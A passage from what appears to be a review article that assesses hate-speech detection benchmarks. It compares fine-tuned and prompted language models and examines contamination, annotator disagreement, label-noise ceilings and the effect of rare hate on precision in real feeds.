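| ToxicSpans | Mark the toxic words | 64.3 | 25.9 | 70.8 |

The 15-point gap between HIPPO and GPT-5-mini depends mostly on the type of task. HIPPO leads by an average of 3.6 points on the five A tasks, which ask only whether a post is abusive, and by almost 20 on the other twelve.

HIPPO's lead over the published systems is less secure, because it wins on only seven of the 17 tasks. Without AMI18 B and HatEval B, the published systems would be ahead by 1.3 points on average. Both tasks further classify posts already labelled abusive, and the published systems may have been scored on a different selection of those posts. A larger, 32-billion-weight version of HIPPO averaged 71.7 and won on 11 tasks.

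Training on a single dataset provides most of the benefit. When Edman and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each test dataset's own training data, the copies averaged 68.0, which is 2.3 points below HIPPO. The combined training helped on 14 tasks, with the largest gain on AMI18 B, where HIPPO could draw on similar categories in EDOS. It hurt slightly on EDOS A and HASOC A. The questions never name the dataset, so on a yes-or-no task HIPPO has to infer from the post which dataset's definition applies.

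### Why prompting wins on HatEval

Models trained on HatEval's outdated training tweets all score similarly on task A. BERTweet scored 56.4, Qwen3-4B trained on HatEval alone scored 55.7, HIPPO scored 56.8, and the 32-billion-weight version scored only 59.8. This narrow range across models of very different sizes suggests that the training data limits the score. GPT-5-mini was not trained on those tweets for this test. The best published result, 70.8, also comes from a prompted model, Google's Flan-UL2, but that model belongs to the same family as Flan-T5 and may have been trained on HatEval.

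The outdated tweets can't be the whole explanation, because then the score should have recovered when Edman's group removed HatEval from the training data. Instead it fell to 52.5, below the 58.1 of untrained Qwen3-4B. The model must also have learned something from the other datasets that lowers its score on HatEval. In many of them, hate against any group counts, and some, such as AMI18, contain misogynous tweets from the same period, from which the model may have learned similar associations.

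GPT-5-mini's score of 66.8 is also only two points above GPT-4's zero-shot score in the Zurich experiment, and five points below GPT-3.5's score when its prompt named the two target groups. On this dataset, adding a one-sentence definition to the prompt seems to improve scores more than two years of progress in models.

The other two tasks on which GPT-5-mini beats HIPPO, HASOC C and OffensEval-2020 B, both involve deciding whether an abusive post has a target. Untrained Qwen3-4B scores higher than GPT-5-mini on both, with 63.4 and 72.8, so these results reflect damage from HIPPO's training more than any particular strength of GPT-5-mini. About 85% of the posts in HASOC and 88% of those in OffensEval are targeted. A model trained on them can learn to answer "targeted" almost every time, which greatly lowers its macro-F1.

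### Why it loses on finer labels

HatEval B shows how much a labeling convention can affect a model's score. According to Edman and colleagues, HatEval's guidelines count a tweet as targeted only if it attacks an individual, while HASOC also counts attacks on groups. A model that uses the ordinary meaning of the word will call a tweet against immigrants "targeted", which is an error under HatEval's guidelines. HatEval's training tweets are split almost evenly between the two labels, and a program that always gives the same answer has a macro-F1 of 33 on an even split. GPT-5-mini scored 35, averaged over this question and the one about aggression.

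The hard part of HateXplain is distinguishing "hateful" posts from "offensive" ones. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that 42.6% of the disagreement among HateXplain's annotators is over this distinction. Three BERT models trained on the dataset, including one built to imitate individual annotators, also failed on these borderline posts.

Prompted models do much better on HateXplain when the middle category, offensive, is removed. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) left out the offensive posts and asked models to choose between hate and no hate. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 79.3, Claude Opus 4.6 81.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 87.5. These scores are for the hateful class on a different selection of posts, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-5-mini's 40.8. But they make it unlikely that GPT-5-mini fails to recognise the hate in HateXplain. It probably distinguishes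 hateful from offensive posts differently than the annotators did.

Labelled examples in the prompt can shift that line. In *SMARTER* (2025), GPT-5-chat, a larger relative of GPT-5-mini, averaged 0.62 macro-F1 on all three HateXplain labels when given such examples, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4.1 and 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini. Depending on which examples were used, GPT-5-chat's scores ranged only from 0.61 to 0.63, while GPT-4o-mini's ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. GPT-5-chat still scored below HIPPO's 0.695, although the two studies divided the dataset differently.

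### Leaving one dataset out

To see what HIPPO had learned about abuse in general, Edman's group trained nine more models, each without the training data from a different one of the nine test datasets. They then tested each model on the omitted dataset. The table groups the results by type of task.

| Tasks | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Leave-one-out | Full training | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post abusive? (5 tasks) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
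| All other tasks (12) | 43.3 | 49.4 | 67.0 | 47.2 |
| All 17 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 | 55.3 |

Training on other datasets added 6 points, and adding the training split of the dataset being tested added another 14. The two gains were about equal when the task was to decide whether a post is abusive. On the other tasks, roughly three quarters of the improvement came from the tested dataset's own examples.

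So a large part of HIPPO's advantage comes from learning how particular annotators used their labels. On HatEval B, its score rose from 29.3 without HatEval's training data to 80.0 with it. Those roughly 9,000 tweets can hardly have improved its understanding of abuse that much, but they are plenty for learning that "targeted" means "aimed at an individual". When neither model is given the dataset's training split for the test, a four-billion-parameter model trained on related data does about as well as GPT-5-mini.

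A training split shares the test set's topics, slang and label proportions as well as its annotators' rules, and the leave-one-out test can't separate their effects. Some skills carry over almost completely from other datasets. On OffensEval-2020 C, which asks what kind of target a post has, the untrained model scored 43.0, the leave-one-out model 69.8 and HIPPO 70.3. But on HASOC C, training on other datasets lowered the score from 63.4 to 44.0, presumably because some of them use "targeted" differently.

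This is a reason for a platform with its own policy to label some of its own posts. A model trained on public datasets will have learned a mixture of other people's rules, and six points is a small gain from half a million examples.

### Transfer in other experiments

Other studies find that classifiers lose much of their accuracy on a new dataset, but part of the loss can come from how the studies measure it. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual BERT on OLID and tested it on the English part of MLMA, another collection of abusive tweets. Macro-F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431. They attribute the drop mainly to different annotation standards, since MLMA counts a lot of indirect discrimination without swearing as offensive.

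The proportion of offensive tweets also differs, at 28% in OLID's test set and 88% in MLMA's. On OLID, the model caught 68% of the offensive tweets, and its macro-F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. With the same error rates on MLMA, its macro-F1 would be about 0.61, so the change in proportions alone could account for half the drop. The rest may well be due to annotation, including the group's decision to treat every MLMA tweet not labelled purely "normal" as offensive.

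Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, avoided this problem by using AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random hateful post a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and the proportion of hateful posts doesn't affect it. These are some of their results for models fine-tuned on HateXplain:

| Model | AUC on HateXplain | Average AUC on four other datasets |
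|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.866 | 0.688 |
| RoBERTa | 0.873 | 0.709 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.925 | 0.862 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.915 | 0.864 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.924 | 0.658 |

Larger language models usually kept more of their accuracy than BERT-type models, though Mistral 24B was an exception. This fits HIPPO's results on the simpler tasks, where training on other datasets helped.

Girón's group also tried a prompting method that relies less on the word "hate". They had a model answer ten questions about each post, such as whether it uses a slur, dehumanises its target or merely quotes somebody else, and a small decision tree turned the answers into a label. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUC on HateXplain rose from 0.605 with a direct question to 0.802 with this method, even though the tree was trained only on other datasets. The ten questions came with explanations and examples, which the direct prompt lacked,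 so splitting up the task may not account for the whole gain.

In *LLMs and Finetuning*, Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report much better transfer between datasets. They trained small classifiers on the internal representations of LLaMA and Vicuna, two open models with seven billion weights each. Their best F1 scores when testing on a different dataset were between 0.95 and 1.0. The score on OLID was 0.999, which is hard to believe because crowdworkers often disagreed on its labels. Nasir and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers objected to overlapping training and test sets and to "implausibly high" scores. They suspect that the models had seen some datasets in pre-training, and they could not reproduce their own results three months later.

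A simpler error could also be responsible. They describe feeding each post to the language model in a format with fields for an instruction, the post and the output. In their fine-tuning data, the output field holds the correct label. If that field was still filled in when they extracted the representations, the classifier only had to read off the answer, and it would have done so equally well on every dataset. Either way, the scores are not reliable evidence about transfer.

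### A weak version of prompting

Edman's group left definitions and annotation guidelines out of GPT-5-mini's prompts because many of the datasets don't provide them. That is reasonable for a uniform experiment, but a moderation team would normally tell a model what its labels mean. The prompt for GPT-5.1 in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, for instance, refers the model to a definition and examples. It is hard to predict how much a definition would have helped GPT-5-mini, since *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* found that the effect varied between the three models it tested.

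The group also left out few-shot results because none of their few-shot prompts beat the zero-shot one, and they ran GPT-5-mini only at its default "medium" level of reasoning. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) describes GPT-5-mini as a mid-sized model, below the full-scale GPT-5. The results on ParaDetox suggest there was a lot of room for improvement. GPT-5-mini scored 35.3, while the best published system scored 74.2 by prompting DeepSeek, a far larger model, in several steps.

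A stronger model may not be much better at deciding whether a post is hateful. Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the offensive posts from four datasets and averaged macro-F1 across them. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the hosted models, scored 81.0, Claude Opus 4.6 81.7, DeepSeek V4-Flash 82.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 83.5. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 13 hate-speech datasets scored 82.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 on HateXplain but only 48.0 on Measuring Hate Speech, which grades posts by severity, so a threshold that suited one dataset was badly wrong for the other.

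### The reply on contamination

Edman and colleagues accept that Qwen3 and GPT-5-mini have very probably seen many of the test posts, and that nobody outside the companies can tell whether they also saw the labels. They argue that the comparison is still fair because there is no reason to expect GPT-5-mini to be less contaminated than Qwen3. If that is right, contamination would favour GPT-5-mini or neither model, so it would not explain HIPPO's lead.

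The scores offer some support. HateXplain's labels had been public for years when OpenAI trained GPT-5-mini, and a model that remembered many of them would have scored higher than 40.8. The ParaDetox test set is not freely available online, and the group got it from the organisers. HIPPO still leads on it by almost 30 points, but the task involves rewriting, so this result can't settle the question for labels.

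Contamination could still affect the comparison between untrained Qwen3-4B and its fine-tuned versions, although the group also claims that it can't because they share the same starting point. A model may have memorised labels that it doesn't produce when given an unfamiliar prompt. Fine-tuning on the same dataset's training split, with the same question and set of answers, could make those labels easier to retrieve. Some of the 14-point difference between leave-one-out and full training could then come from recall.

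HIPPO's training data may also contain test posts. Many of the datasets draw on Twitter, so a tweet in one dataset's test set could appear in another's training data. The deduplication compared training examples with one another, and the paper describes no similar search for test posts. Outsiders can check for this overlap in the datasets that supplied HIPPO's 649,761 training examples, but not in OpenAI's training data.

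## Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on labels from different annotators

HIPPO's results suggest that a fine-tuned classifier mostly learns how particular annotators use their labels, so it should matter who the annotators are. In *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on labels from five groups of people who had all judged the same comments. The paper came out online on 23 January 2026, and the University of Zurich, where several of the team work, lists it in the *European Journal of Political Research*.

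### Five groups and one set of comments

The corpus has only 494 German-language comments from the websites of two Swiss newspapers, including some that moderators had hidden or deleted. Three of the authors wrote the reference labels. They worked separately, agreed on about 80% of the comments, and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. They labelled 238 comments as harmful and 256 as harmless. The harmful comments were either hate speech (an attack on a group) or "toxic" (an insult that doesn't target a group).

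At least three people from each group labelled every comment, and the majority decided the group's label. The activists were volunteers for a women's rights organisation, and Appen and Prolific are companies that recruit paid crowdworkers. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Group | People | All three agree (harmful or not) | Alpha, harmful or not | Alpha, three classes |
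|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, before discussion | 3 | 82% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Research assistants | 3 | 63% | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Activists | 107 | 66% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Prolific workers | 53 | 55% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Citizen scientists | 24 | 51% | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Appen workers | 17 | 31% | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Three people labelling by coin toss would all agree on 25% of the comments, so the Appen workers did little better than chance. The other agreement figures are normal for this kind of work. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites an alpha of 0.5 for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages and 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech.

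The research assistants came closest to the experts, with an F1 of 0.84 on harmful comments. The activists had the highest precision and the lowest recall. The experts usually agreed with the activists about the comments they flagged, but the activists missed many others that the experts considered harmful.

### Scores after fine-tuning

Umansky and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini separately on 100 and 250 comments. The comments were the same for every group of annotators, so only the labels differed. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for 100 comments and the second is for 250. The paper's main measure for the two-class task is F1 for harmful comments. The macro-F1 scores are calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers in the paper's supplement.

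| Training labels | F1, harmful comments | Macro-F1, harmful or not | Macro-F1, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Research assistants | 0.78, 0.83 | 0.79, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.71 |
| Activists | 0.71, 0.68 | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.64, 0.59 |
| Prolific workers | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.47, 0.47 |
| Citizen scientists | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.51, 0.55 |
| Appen workers | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.73, 0.70 | 0.48, 0.57 |

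On the main measure, only the model fine-tuned on 250 labels from research assistants beats the zero-shot model. Umansky and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps only when the annotators recognise hate speech better than the zero-shot model does.

That conclusion depends partly on the measure. F1 for harmful comments does not count harmless comments correctly left unflagged. This favours models that flag too much, such as the zero-shot model, which flagged 332 of the 494 comments, 106 of them wrongly. The Prolific labels also improve the two-class score when it is measured by macro-F1.

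Fine-tuning on the research assistants' labels cut false alarms from 106 to 40, but missed comments rose from 12 to 39 and recall dropped from 0.95 to 0.84. The paper says these labels raised precision without much loss of recall, which understates the loss. Many newspapers would still accept it in exchange for fewer false alarms.

The fine-tuned models reproduced their annotators' labeling patterns. With 250 of the activists' labels, precision reached 0.88 and recall fell to 0.56. The Prolific workers rarely used the label "toxic", and after training on 100 of their labels GPT-4o-mini never used it. It labeled 63 of the 94 toxic comments as hate speech and the other 31 as harmless, which is why its three-class score is so low.

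### The change of instructions

The human coders first decided whether a comment was harmful, then chose the target, with "toxic" as the option for comments that attacked no group. The zero-shot prompt followed the same two steps. Umansky's group found two-stage answers impractical for fine-tuning, so they asked a single question with three possible answers: hate speech, toxic speech or neither.

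The supplement says that the fine-tuned and zero-shot models are directly comparable because both were tested with the same prompt. But the headline zero-shot score of 0.79 comes from the annotators' two-step prompt, so the paper's main comparison changes both the instructions and the training. With the fine-tuning prompt, the supplement reports an F1 of only 0.54 for the zero-shot model. Every fine-tuned version would be a large improvement over that baseline, even the one trained on Appen's nearly random labels.

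However, the 0.54 looks like a scoring mistake. In the three-class results for this prompt, the untrained model answered "toxic" 261 times. The two-class score counts those answers as "harmless", although "toxic" counts as harmful for every other version. If "toxic" is counted as harmful here too, the untrained model caught 230 of the 238 harmful comments and wrongly flagged 144 others, for an F1 of 0.75.

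With 0.75 as the baseline, fine-tuning on 250 labels from research assistants adds eight points instead of four. The citizen scientists' labels and the larger Prolific set add one or two points, and the activists' labels still lower the score. On the three-class task, the model scores 0.56 with this prompt before fine-tuning, so the activists' labels also help on that task. The research assistants are the best source of labels with either baseline, but the results don't support the claim that only annotators who outperform the model are useful.

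### Training comments in the test set

The counts for every fine-tuned version add up to 494, the size of the whole corpus, so the test seems to have included the comments used for training. The larger training set makes up just over half of the corpus. This is a form of label contamination, although each model was trained on its own group's labels and not the experts'. Memorising those labels would move each model's score towards that of its annotators, which is roughly the pattern the paper reports.

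Memory alone probably doesn't explain the best result. The research assistants' F1 implies that they matched the experts on about 85% of comments. If the model had recalled the assistants' labels for 250 comments and kept its zero-shot accuracy of 76% on the other 244, it would have been right about 80% of the time. It was right 84% of the time, so it probably improved on unfamiliar comments too. This is a rough estimate, and scoring those 244 comments separately would be much better. Umansky and colleagues have put their replication materials on Harvard's Dataverse, so another researcher may be able to do this.

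### The highest score that noisy labels allow

A benchmark score measures agreement with the labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose a two-class test has 1,000 posts and 150 of the labels are wrong at random. A perfect classifier disagrees with all 150 and scores 85%. For a classifier whose true accuracy is $a$, on a test where a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the expected score is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

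The second term covers wrong answers that happen to match wrong labels. With $a = 0.9$ and $e = 0.15$, the score is 0.78.

A classifier that scored 95% on this test would have to match at least 100 of the 150 wrong labels. Nothing in the posts predicts random mistakes, so the obvious explanation would be that the classifier had learned the labels themselves. If it was otherwise perfect, it would have needed to memorise about two thirds of the test set. Implausibly high agreement with noisy labels is therefore a warning sign of contamination, and the 0.999 that Nasir and colleagues reported on OLID should raise suspicion.

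If each of OLID's 860 test labels had a 15% chance of being wrong, a perfect classifier would score 85% on average, and usually between 82.6% and 87.4%, so a score slightly above 85% could be due to chance.

A score below the ceiling, such as GPT-4's 65 on HatEval, doesn't rule out contamination either, because memorising some of the labels may not raise a model's score to the ceiling.

In practice nobody knows $e$, but Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the lowest achievable error from annotators' votes. If $c_i$ is the share of annotators who put item $i$ in the first class, the estimate for $n$ items is

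$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(c_i,\, 1-c_i)$$

A post that six of ten people call hateful contributes 0.4 to the estimate, because even the best single answer will disagree with four of them. The estimate needs many votes per item and would be unreliable with only three per comment, as in the Swiss study.

Ishida's group tried the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with about 50 votes each, and a recent image model's error appeared to fall below the theoretical limit. They first suspected overfitting to the test set. Part of the explanation was that the original labels came from a different procedure, in which people checked images already found by searching for a term. The later annotators had to name the object in a tiny, blurred picture, so they disagreed more and made the task look harder than it was. When the group also took the test labels from the later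 annotators, the model's error was at or slightly above the limit. A model can therefore wrongly appear to beat the limit when the limit and the test labels come from different annotators.

Label errors are often systematic. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and had five crowdworkers check each label reviewed. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average, and 2.9% in a set of film reviews. Most of the errors were systematic, and larger image models reproduced them more often than smaller ones. The larger models could learn the same kinds of error from the training labels without having seen the test set.

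A fine-tuned model can therefore exceed the ceiling without test-set contamination. Contamination is a more likely explanation when a zero-shot model exceeds it, since that model is supposed to have had no access to the annotators' labels.

### Disagreement as a difference of opinion

All of this treats the minority's labels as mistakes, an assumption many researchers reject. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein) argues that disagreement about hate speech may reflect systematic differences between groups, and that the people a post targets may be a small fraction of the annotators. If two of ten annotators belong to the targeted group and both find a post hateful, the other eight can outvote them, and majority voting then discards the labels of the two people best placed to judge. *Jury Learning* makes a similar objection to majority voting and has developers choose explicitly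 whose opinions a classifier should follow, and in what proportions.

There is good evidence that annotators' backgrounds and attitudes affect their labels. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) studied 109 crowdworkers labelling sexist posts and found that their politics, personality and own sexist attitudes affected what they called hate speech.

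Some disagreement is still error. The annotators in *ToxiREX* (2026) reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and set aside differing answers that could both be right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and annotators usually accepted the other reading as valid.

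*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separated slips from settled opinions using annotators who had rated the same comment more than once. In the Jigsaw data, on comments where 55% to 60% of ratings agreed, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time. This implies that any one answer had about an 18% chance of differing from the person's usual one. For a comment that six of ten people called toxic, the method estimates that 54% of the answers are settled "toxic" opinions, 28% are settled "not toxic" opinions and 18% are slips.

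When Gordon's group scored a classifier against these settled opinions instead of the majority labels, its AUC (where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.973 to 0.726. A program that always gave the majority's answer would reach only 0.734, so the classifier had almost no room to improve. The score of 0.973 showed that the classifier could predict the majority label, but not that most individual users would be happy with its decisions.

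In the Swiss study, "annotation quality" also means how closely an annotator's labels match those of three of the authors, who say that hate speech has no absolute ground truth. The activists' low recall may partly reflect a higher threshold for calling a comment harmful. The Appen workers' near-random answers are harder to attribute to a different point of view, and fine-tuning on more of their labels lowered the two-class scores.

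The distinction also affects the contamination test. A model can learn a group's settled opinions from training posts, so it can closely match that group's majority labels without having seen the test set, as Gordon's classifier did. Only slips that remain after the majority vote are unpredictable, so only they limit how well an uncontaminated model can score. Counting all disagreement as error sets that limit too low and makes good models look contaminated. Researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from slips by asking the same annotators some of the questions twice, as in the Jigsaw data.

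## Tests on newer posts and in other languages

Most of the test sets described so far contain a far higher proportion of abuse than real platforms. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, instead tested classifiers on a random sample of tweets. GPT-5.1 did badly, largely because hateful tweets are rare. Smaller studies used Turkish and German posts whose labels the models had little or no chance to memorise.

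### One day on Twitter

The sample comes from a collection of about 375 million public tweets and retweets posted over 24 hours starting on 21 September 2022. Tonneau's group dropped the retweets and drew 30,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time, which protected groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender.

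Of the 240,000 tweets, 706 (0.29%) were hateful, compared with 42% of HatEval's test set.

| Language | Hateful tweets, of 30,000 | Share | Perspective API, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 |
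| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 |

Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks tweets from most to least hateful. It is 1 if all the hateful tweets come first, and roughly equal to the share of hateful tweets if the order is random. Perspective's score of 0.11 in English is almost 60 times what a random order would give, but still poor. The group tested up to five open fine-tuned classifiers per language, and Perspective beat them in all eight languages.

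The share of hateful tweets depends on the definition as well as the platform. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, used a smaller sample from the same day but also counted attacks on political groups, such as a tweet calling the Greens vermin. Under that definition, 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, four times the share under Twitter's policy.

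The prompt for GPT-5.1 defined hate speech and listed five typical forms of it, from threats to "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. It instructed the model to treat merely offensive, political or profane posts as harmless and to answer with a 1 or a 0. These answers, like the forced labels in the Zurich experiment, leave no threshold to adjust. Tonneau and colleagues plot precision and recall for each language but do not tabulate them, and they describe the pattern as high recall with very low precision.

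Figures for each language would be imprecise anyway. There are only 58 hateful tweets in English, so a measured recall of 80% could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

The annotators also often disagreed about the labels. The study sorted 423 of the hateful tweets by how many of the three annotators had called them hateful. All three had done so for 103 tweets, two for 151 and only one for 169. The lead author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. On average, an annotator caught about 61% of these 423 tweets, so a model that misses some of them may be no worse than a trained native speaker.

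### Why benchmarks mislead

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 0.5% of posts are hateful, then 100,000 posts include 500 hateful ones, of which it catches 400. It also flags 2% of the other 99,500, which makes 1,990 false alarms. Precision is 400 out of 2,390, or 17%. In general, if $h$ is the share of hateful posts, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the share of harmless posts flagged,

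$$\text{precision} = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-h)f}$$

The table applies the same classifier to 100,000 posts at different shares of hate.

| Share hateful | Hateful posts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (HatEval) | 33,600 | 1,160 | 97% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 1,800 | 82% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 1,990 | 17% |
| 0.29% (Twitter sample) | 232 | 1,994 | 10% |

A classifier with an almost perfect benchmark score can thus be wrong in nine out of ten of its flags on a real feed. For half of its flags to be right at Twitter's rate of 0.29%, it could flag only about one in 430 harmless posts.

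The 2% is an assumption, and a rate measured on a benchmark would be too pessimistic for a feed. Benchmarks built from keyword searches include harmless posts that are rude or political, but most tweets in a random sample don't resemble hate speech, and a classifier should rarely flag them. The rarity of hate lowers precision while the easier harmless posts raise it, so only a test on representative posts can measure the combined effect.

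*HateDay* compares models' performance on both kinds of data. The table gives average precision, in percent, for Perspective and for the small version of Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion weights, prompted without examples. The academic data combine the existing hate-speech datasets in each language.

| Language | Llama 3.1, academic data | Llama 3.1, random tweets | Perspective, academic data | Perspective, random tweets |
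|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10.0 | 1.2 | 18.7 | 10.2 |
| English | 38.8 | 4.6 | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| French | 33.5 | 7.3 | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| German | 18.9 | 5.8 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| Indonesian | 62.8 | 2.5 | 65.5 | 11.1 |
| Portuguese | 15.5 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| Spanish | 39.4 | 7.2 | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| Turkish | 39.3 | 2.9 | 31.4 | 6.5 |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate how well detection works in practice. This is right as a warning to moderators, but the drop in average precision doesn't measure how much worse the classifiers became at separating hateful from harmless posts. Average precision falls when hateful posts are rarer, even if a classifier separates them from harmless posts equally well on both datasets. In French, Perspective's score barely changed, which suggests that it separated hateful from harmless posts better in the feed than in the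 academic data.

Llama 3.1 scored lower than Perspective on random tweets in every language, including Turkish, which Perspective doesn't officially support. Its Arabic score was the lowest in the table, and Flan-T5 had also done badly in Arabic, Greek and Turkish on the OffensEval tests. The group chose small models to save on computing, so a larger one might do better.

A poor classifier can still help human moderators. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best fine-tuned classifier for each language scored highest. Moderators who read only those tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, rather than one in every 340. The false alarms are mostly understandable. Offensive tweets that attack no protected group made up 38% of the top 0.5%, and others quoted hate speech to report or criticise it. As tested, GPT-5.1 could not rank tweets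 this way because it gave no scores.

### Turkish tweets about refugees

The "ChatGPT" in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Ability to Detect Hate Speech in Turkish Tweets* (Dehghan and Yanikoglu, 2024) is text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI released in November 2022. Dehghan and Yanikoglu compared it with BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT that they fine-tuned on 5,924 tweets about immigrants and refugees. The test set has 1,480 tweets, 361 of them hateful.

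| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Hateful tweets caught, of 361 | Harmless tweets flagged, of 1,119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, fine-tuned | 82.22% | 74.9 | 208 | 110 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 70.81% | 58.5 | 121 | 192 |
| ChatGPT, seven examples | 65.81% | 60.2 | 209 | 354 |

A program that never flags anything would be 75.6% accurate, which is better than ChatGPT with either prompt, so the counts are more informative than accuracy here. With seven examples, ChatGPT caught as many hateful tweets as BERTurk but produced more than three times as many false positives. The paper says the examples helped ChatGPT avoid false positives, but by its own counts, false positives rose from 192 to 354. That claim seems to be based on the average precision of the two classes, which did rise slightly.

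The prompts were weak. Neither defined hate speech, and one of the seven examples demands the deportation of every asylum seeker so that the country can be "cleansed" of them, but is labeled "no". A model could reasonably take this example to mean that calls to exclude a group don't count as hate speech, although the dataset has a category for them.

Dehghan and Yanikoglu also asked ChatGPT to rate the strength of hate from 0 to 4. Its mean squared error was 2.49 without examples and 3.10 with them, compared with 0.46 for BERTurk. Always answering 0 would have given an error of 0.72. But the zero-shot prompt didn't explain the scale, on which 1 means an insult, 2 exclusion, 3 a wish for harm and 4 a threat. ChatGPT couldn't guess this scheme, but it might have been able to apply it if the prompt had explained it.

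### German newspaper comments

GPT-4o did much better in a German test where the prompt included the annotators' rules. In *Digital Guardians*, Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025) used 1,592 reader comments from HOCON34k, a collection from German newspapers' websites. The rules cover insults and vulgar language as well as attacks on groups, and 329 of the comments break them. The researchers compared GPT-4o with Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation API (a ready-made filter for harmful text) and a BERT model fine-tuned on the same collection. Where they repeated the test, the counts below are averages over three runs. Macro-F1 is calculated from the counts.

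| Classifier | Hateful comments caught, of 329 | Harmless comments flagged, of 1,263 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 225 | 207 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 253 | 290 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 228 | 219 | 0.73 |
| Moderation API | 231 | 383 | 0.64 |
| Perspective, flagging at 0.38 | 154 | 187 | 0.66 |
| Perspective, flagging at 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 280 | 577 | 0.58 |

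Macro-F1 puts BERT at a disadvantage here because its developers set its threshold low to suit the newspapers' moderators, who check every comment anyway and mainly want few misses. On the paper's main measure, which gives extra weight to recall, GPT-4o with one example scored 0.71 and BERT 0.65. This lead is smaller than the one on macro-F1, but it is still one of the clearer wins for a prompted model over a model fine-tuned on matching data. The two ready-made filters were also at a disadvantage, because they apply their owners' definitions rather than the newspapers'.

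Weber and colleagues then corrected the test labels. Three annotators reviewed the 314 comments where GPT-4o's zero-shot answer differed from the label. They did not see GPT-4o's answers, and they changed 201 labels. With the new labels, GPT-4o's best score on the main measure rose to 0.83 and BERT's to 0.72. The paper acknowledges that this procedure favours GPT-4o. Nobody reviewed the comments that zero-shot GPT-4o and the original annotator had both mislabelled, so the zero-shot model could only gain.

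The paper doesn't discuss a second problem. With four examples, GPT-4o flagged 450 comments in the first run of the original test and 655 in the first run after the correction. The comments were the same except for one that the group had removed, and new labels can't change how many comments a model flags. GPT-4o must have answered differently the second time, so its higher score doesn't come from better labels alone. The original figures are safer to cite.

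### Sarcasm on a Turkish forum

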